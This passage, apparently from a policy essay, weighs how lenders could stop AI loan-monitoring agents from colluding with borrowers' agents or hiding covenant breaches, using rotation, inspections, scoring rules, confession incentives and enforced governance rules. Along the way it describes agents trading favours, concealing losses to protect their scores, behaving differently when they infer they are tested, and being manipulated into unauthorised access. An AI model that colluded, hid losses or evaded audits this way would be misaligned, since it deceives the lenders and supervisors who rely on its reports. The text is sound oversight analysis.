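Banks rotate loan officers so that they cannot hide bad news for long or keep up a side deal with a borrower. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives another reason for rotation: regulators who deal with one industry for years may adopt its way of thinking without realising it. Rotation worked at the Argentine bank because an officer's successor had no reason to protect the old loans.

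Replacing one copy of an AI model with another does almost none of this. The new copy applies the same policy to the same records, so if the first copy accepted a doubtful add-back, the second almost certainly will too. To get a fresh judgment, the lender has to change the agent's memory, its model or the way it is scored. The table shows how each change is likely to affect harmful waivers, depending on their cause.

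| What the lender changes | Waivers from an exchange of favours | Waivers from a habit learned in training | Waivers from a score that rewards them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the copy | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| The memory | Stop, but may restart | Continue | Continue |
| The model | May continue if the new model reads the old notes | May stop | Continue |
| The score | May continue | May continue | May stop |

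Cahyono's experiment suggests changing the memory and the score together, since neither change was reliable alone. That experiment did not involve loans, but a lender could run a similar test on its own files. The lender would take old loans with known outcomes, cut each record off on the day of a breach, and have the agent decide again with one thing changed at a time. If harmful waivers fell only when the score changed, a second model would be a waste of money. The test would miss anything that depends on the borrower's reaction, because the borrower's behavior in old files is already fixed.

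The main objection to rotation is that the lender loses what the old monitor knew about the firm. AI makes this loss easier to avoid. Few banks could afford to send two officers to every borrower, but a lender could keep the original agent on the account and have a second model review one file in ten. The reviewer should work from the original documents, because the original agent's notes would pass on its opinions.

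Rotation also works on people partly because their record stays with them when they move. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* points out that developers can copy, alter or restart an AI agent with almost no effort, and that a slightly changed version might begin with a clean record. A lender that updated its agent every quarter could unintentionally erase the evidence against the agent each time. It would be safer to keep the record under the name of the supplier or the team that runs the agent.

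### Sending in inspectors

Inspectors look for losses that a lender has kept out of its accounts. The best evidence that inspections reduce evergreening comes from Portugal. In *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues studied two rounds of inspections at the country's eight largest banking groups. The first, in the second half of 2012, covered construction, real estate and closely linked businesses. The second, in 2013, covered loans to companies in all sectors.

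The inspectors went through credit files one by one, questioned loan officers and could visit borrowers. They examined loans to 2,856 firms in the first round and 2,206 in the second, and chose many of them at random. They concluded that the banks had to recognise another €861 million of losses after the first round and €1.1 billion after the second, each a little over 2% of the loans examined. They did not tell any bank to stop lending to any firm.

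Bonfim and colleagues counted a firm as a zombie mainly if it owed more than its assets were worth. They compared inspected banks with other banks lending to the same firm, zombies with healthier firms at the same bank, and lending before the inspections with lending afterwards. Inspected banks became about four percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie, about 20% below the usual rate. Within a year of the inspection, the inspected banks' zombie borrowers were one to two percentage points more likely to default.

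After the first round of inspections, banks cut back on refinancing zombie firms only in the sectors that the inspectors had covered. Fear of the inspectors does not seem to explain this, because a general fear of being caught should have affected other sectors too. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that once a bank had recognised a loss, it gained nothing by lending more to conceal it. Inspecting an AI agent's decisions on property loans is therefore unlikely to improve its decisions on loans to retailers.

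The inspections took 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors a total of 153,000 hours, or about 30 hours per firm. Bonfim and colleagues put the cost at around €10 million, which is about one cent for every €100 of loans examined. The inspections also used the banks' staff time, and inspectors who question borrowers may damage a bank's reputation with them. AI could read the files much faster, so a lender might be able to inspect every loan, but AI could not replace visits to borrowers, such as the count of Tricolor's cars.

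Inspectors can rerun an AI agent on the same case to see whether it reaches the same decision, which they can't do with a loan officer. But the rerun may make the agent look better than it is. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that language models can behave differently when they infer that they are being tested. Inspectors would learn more from the record of what the agent did when real money was at stake.

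The strongest argument against tough inspections is that they may close firms worth saving, since a firm can owe more than it owns and still have a good business. Bonfim and colleagues found that industries more exposed to the inspections later had more new firms and higher average productivity. The economy therefore seems to have benefited overall, but some of the firms that defaulted might have recovered.

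Inspectors may also have their own reasons to be lenient. Bonfim and colleagues describe theories in which national regulators tolerate bad loans to keep their country's banks competitive. The Portuguese inspections involved the International Monetary Fund and European institutions, which made such leniency less likely. A lender's internal auditors could also tolerate bad loans if their bonuses depended on this year's reported profit.

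### Scoring what turns up later

A lender can also try to make its agent report losses before any inspector arrives. Tirole's condition for preventing side deals sets a minimum reward for reporting a breach. The lender can also penalise silence, so that the agent loses little for a breach it reports and a lot for one that an audit later finds. Argentine loan officers faced a similar incentive, because they lost more business when a successor exposed a bad loan than when they reported it themselves.

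The penalty needed to deter silence depends on how often auditors check. In the earlier example, the lender's agent saved 6 points by not reporting a breach. If auditors check one file in ten and catch every breach in it, the penalty has to be more than 60 points, because 0.1 × 60 = 6. If they check half the files, it has to be more than 12. Points cost a lender nothing, so it can set a large penalty for an agent, while a bank can dismiss a human officer only once. But an agent facing a very large penalty would report every doubtful case, and analysts would have to read them all. The penalty should therefore apply only to breaches that the agent could have confirmed from its records.

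For waivers, the agent's score should depend on what the lender eventually recovers. The drawback is that it may take years to learn whether a waiver was wise. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that AI agents struggle most in fields where nobody can quickly verify the results.

Training the agent on past loans would avoid the wait but could teach it the wrong lessons. A loan that a firm repaid by taking out another loan looks like a success. If the bank liquidated a firm, nobody knows whether it would have recovered.

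Another option is to score the agent's forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure that penalises the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If the true chance of full repayment is p and the agent forecasts f, its expected penalty is

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f²

The expected penalty is lowest when the forecast f equals the true probability p, which gives the agent a reason to forecast honestly. In the earlier example, the firm had a 10% chance of repaying in full, and a rescue was worthwhile only if that chance was above about 27%. An agent that claimed 30% to justify a rescue would have an expected penalty of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast. The difference is small, so the lender would have to weight the penalty heavily. The agent could also avoid the penalty by liquidating the firm, because no one could then check whether the forecast was right.

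Studies of human loan officers support part of this approach. They show how much harm a bad score can do, but none tested pay based on final recoveries.

### Penalties, confessions and enforced rules

Other proposals come from measures used against cartels, which *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* sorts into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance, which includes rotation. Sanctions on an AI agent could mean a lower score, the loss of its memory or some of its tools, or a ban from dealing with certain partners. The paper describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning agents lost points for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. A lender could penalise an agent that granted more waivers than average, but this would achieve little if every lender's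 agent was too lenient.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, penalised retaliation instead of the price. Their Q-learning agents received

new reward = original reward − λ × D

where λ sets the size of the penalty. D measures how differently an agent behaves after its rival has cooperated and after it has not, from 0 for no difference to 1 for completely different behaviour. If a lender's agent waived 80% of breaches after a favour from the borrower's agent and 20% otherwise, D would be 0.6. With λ at 5, the agent would lose 3 points a quarter. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough penalty removes collusion that depends on the threat of punishment. It also substantially reduced collusion in simulated markets.

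Loans need some retaliation, however. A covenant restrains managers only if the lender treats a firm differently after a breach, and this penalty would discourage the lender's agent from doing so. The lender would have to limit the penalty to how its agent responds to favours. Even then, complete and timely data from a borrower could be either a favour to the agent or a good reason to trust the firm. The penalty also would not stop an agent from waiving breaches, whatever the borrower does, if its score rewards waivers.

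**Confessions.** Competition authorities often give immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. When European truck makers fixed prices, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the others paid a total of €2.93 billion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* proposes giving the same immunity to the first AI agent that reports a collusive pattern and hands over its logs.

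Immunity may not be enough to make a colluding agent confess. Suppose a side deal earns each agent 5 points, with a 10% chance that an auditor discovers it and takes 20 points from each. Staying silent is worth an average of 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3 points, while confessing ends the deal and earns nothing, so neither agent will confess unless it expects the other to do so first. A reward of more than 3 points would make confessing the better choice, but agents could then make deals in order to report them. Agents that have colluded tacitly may have no agreement to confess. In a loan, the two agents also answer to different owners, so both sets of owners would have to promise immunity.

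**Enforced rules.** Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether outside enforcement works better than telling agents not to collude. Two AI agents, each running a firm, repeatedly chose how much to produce of several goods. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in different goods. Half the pairings used the same model on both sides and half used different ones. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules:

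- **No rules.** The agents simply tried to make a profit.
- **A written ban.** The agents' instructions prohibited collusion.
- **A governance graph.** A public document listed the states an agent could be in, the evidence that would move it from one state to another, the penalties, and the ways back to good standing. One program looked for signs of collusion in the market results, and another applied the listed penalties and kept a permanent log.

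Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with the governance graph. Average severity fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the study's scale. The enforcing program never rewrote the agents' decisions, so the agents changed their behaviour in response to the penalties and the public rules. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. In Keppo and colleagues' study, by contrast, an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices well below the competitive level, so instructions alone seem to be an unpredictable safeguard.

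A lender could write a similar graph for its own agent. A first waiver might need only a recorded reason, while a second in a row would need a human decision and an outside valuation of the borrower. Evidence of collusion would be harder to find than in the experiment, where everyone could see how much each firm produced, and both the enforcement program and the researchers looked for collusion in those results. A harmful waiver looks much the same as a wise one until the borrower recovers or fails, so the rules could respond only to warning signs, such as a recovery forecast that rises just before a waiver. Sound rescues will sometimes show the same signs, so a warning sign should lead to a review rather than an automatic penalty.

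### Separate models and separate records

These penalties don't help when both agents make the same honest mistake. The lender then needs a check that is likely to fail on different cases than the agents do. Among people, a second opinion can work very well, as it did for the riskier mortgages that Berg studied.

Using a second AI model from another company may add little independence, as Kim and colleagues found, so separate records would probably help more. An auditor's system might work from bank payments and customers' confirmations while the lender's agent works from the borrower's accounts. The auditor's system might then catch an invented invoice even if it ran on the same model as the other two agents. In the earlier example, if the auditor independently missed one breach in ten, the share of breaches that everyone misses would fall from 6.4% to 0.64%.

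Separate records would not settle whether closing a warehouse counts as a one-off cost. For questions of interpretation like this, the lender needs a different reader, such as a lawyer.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If a fund runs 600 covenant tests a quarter and its system wrongly flags 5% of them, it gets 30 false alarms. Adding a second, independent system with the same false-alarm rate raises the total to about 59. Analysts who tire of false alarms may start dismissing real breaches. There may also be too few unrelated models for the borrower, lender and auditor to each use a different one, and the lender may not know which model the borrower uses.

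### Lenders with nothing to protect

Another remedy for evergreening is to involve a lender with no legacy debt. Peek and Rosengren's results for Japan's independent non-bank lenders offer some support for this.

One version would require an outside lender to join any new loan to a struggling borrower. This would stop bad rescues, but also good ones, because an outsider would refuse to share a loss-making loan in either case.

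The interest rate an outside lender would charge is more useful than its veto. If an outside lender would charge a firm 14% and the firm's own bank charges 10%, the bank is giving the firm a subsidy of four percentage points, and an auditor could ask whether the old debt justifies the subsidy. AI could make such quotes cheap to produce, but a lender that will never have to lend can quote any rate, so it should have to provide a small part of the loan at the rate it quotes.

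The original lender could also offer to sell the old debt, and the buyer would take on the incentive to save the firm along with it. In the earlier example with a 70% chance of full repayment, an informed buyer would pay up to 77 million, because it would rescue the firm itself. In the example with a 10% chance, it would pay only the 40 million it could get by liquidating. A bid well above the liquidation value is therefore a sign that the firm is worth saving.

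Buyers usually know less than the seller. If they cannot tell the two firms apart and think each equally likely, they will pay at most 58.5 million. A lender holding the better loan will refuse, and buyers who realise this will bid only 40 million for any loan offered. A complete record of the loan would help, because a buyer's agent could study it quickly. But the record contains the borrower's confidential information, and if the buyer's agent resembles the seller's, it may share the seller's optimism. A lender that can easily sell its loans also has less reason to monitor them.

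### Capital to absorb the loss

A lender with plenty of capital should have less reason to hide a loss, but the evidence from human lenders is mixed. Bonfim and colleagues cite several studies in which weakly capitalised banks did more zombie lending. One of these, by Giannetti and Simonov, suggests that government rescues can reduce evergreening if they give banks enough new capital. In Portugal, however, raising capital requirements during a crisis made evergreening worse. Bonfim and colleagues also cite US research by Pierret and Steri, who found that higher capital requirements cannot replace supervision.

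Capital may matter less with an AI agent than with people. A banker may worry about the bank's survival, but an agent that loses points for reporting losses will avoid reporting them even at a well-capitalised bank, so the lender would also have to change how the agent is scored. A better scoring rule could still fail at a weak bank, because managers who can't afford a loss may overrule an agent that reports one. Even ample capital leaves the legacy-debt motive in place, as the well-capitalised US banks in Faria-e-Castro and colleagues' study show. Capital is also expensive for shareholders, who have to provide it before anyone knows which loans will fail.

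### What a lender cannot control alone

A lender can change its own agent's memory and score at any time, but not those of the borrower's agent. Reid and colleagues' framework, written for Australia's industry department, sorts AI deployments by how much control anyone has over the whole system. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs centrally. With each tier, the organisation that runs an agent controls fewer of the safeguards.

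A lender's own agents that approve, monitor and audit loans fall in the first tier. Once the borrower's agent is involved, the loan belongs in the second tier, and the loan agreement is the obvious place for shared rules. It could require the borrower to name the model that prepares its certificates, report any change of model, and log every version of a certificate that its agent tried. An auditor could then see how many attempts it took for a certificate to pass. Borrowers may resist giving a lender this much access, and those with a choice could go to a lender that asks for less.

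Shared rules also have limits. Reid and colleagues leave out failures that occur because the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. That would exclude a fraud like the one alleged at First Brands.

### What supervisors ask for

*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) is the first of two main documents the FSB has published on the subject since late 2025. It drew on 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and describes their monitoring of AI as still at an early stage. Its main list of risks covers dependence on outside suppliers, markets that move together because firms use similar AI, cyberattacks, and weaknesses in models, data and governance. Few authorities collected data on markets moving together, the listed risk closest to two agents making the same mistake. The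 list does not include AI agents on opposite sides of one contract.

The second document is the guidance the FSB completed in October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's 12 voluntary practices, four on governing AI across an institution and eight on managing each system throughout its life. They include testing performance regularly, keeping data accurate, and matching human supervision to each system's risks and autonomy. The one practice on outside companies concerns suppliers of AI, and none of the 12 is specifically about an AI agent run by a borrower or any other counterparty.

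Some of the guidance would still help. Under the final version, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA. The draft's example was a financial transaction above a certain size. A lender that copied this example would miss most waivers, because a waiver moves no money. It would need other triggers, such as a second extension for the same borrower or a breach that the agent closes without action. Human approval is also limited because the person approving a waiver may know only what the agent included in its summary.

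PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning in the final text that an agent's behaviour can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A lender's agent receives new text from the borrower's agent every quarter, so testing before launch cannot cover everything it will read. DIGIT describes a case in the guidance where a life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to access systems without permission.

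Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, broadly agreed with the risks listed in the June draft. Its *Response to Consultation* called the list comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". But an exchange of favours between a lender's agent and a borrower's agent occurs between institutions. The guidance also does not apply to most corporate borrowers, because they are not financial institutions. A supervisor could therefore find that a lender followed all 12 practices without examining the borrower's agent.
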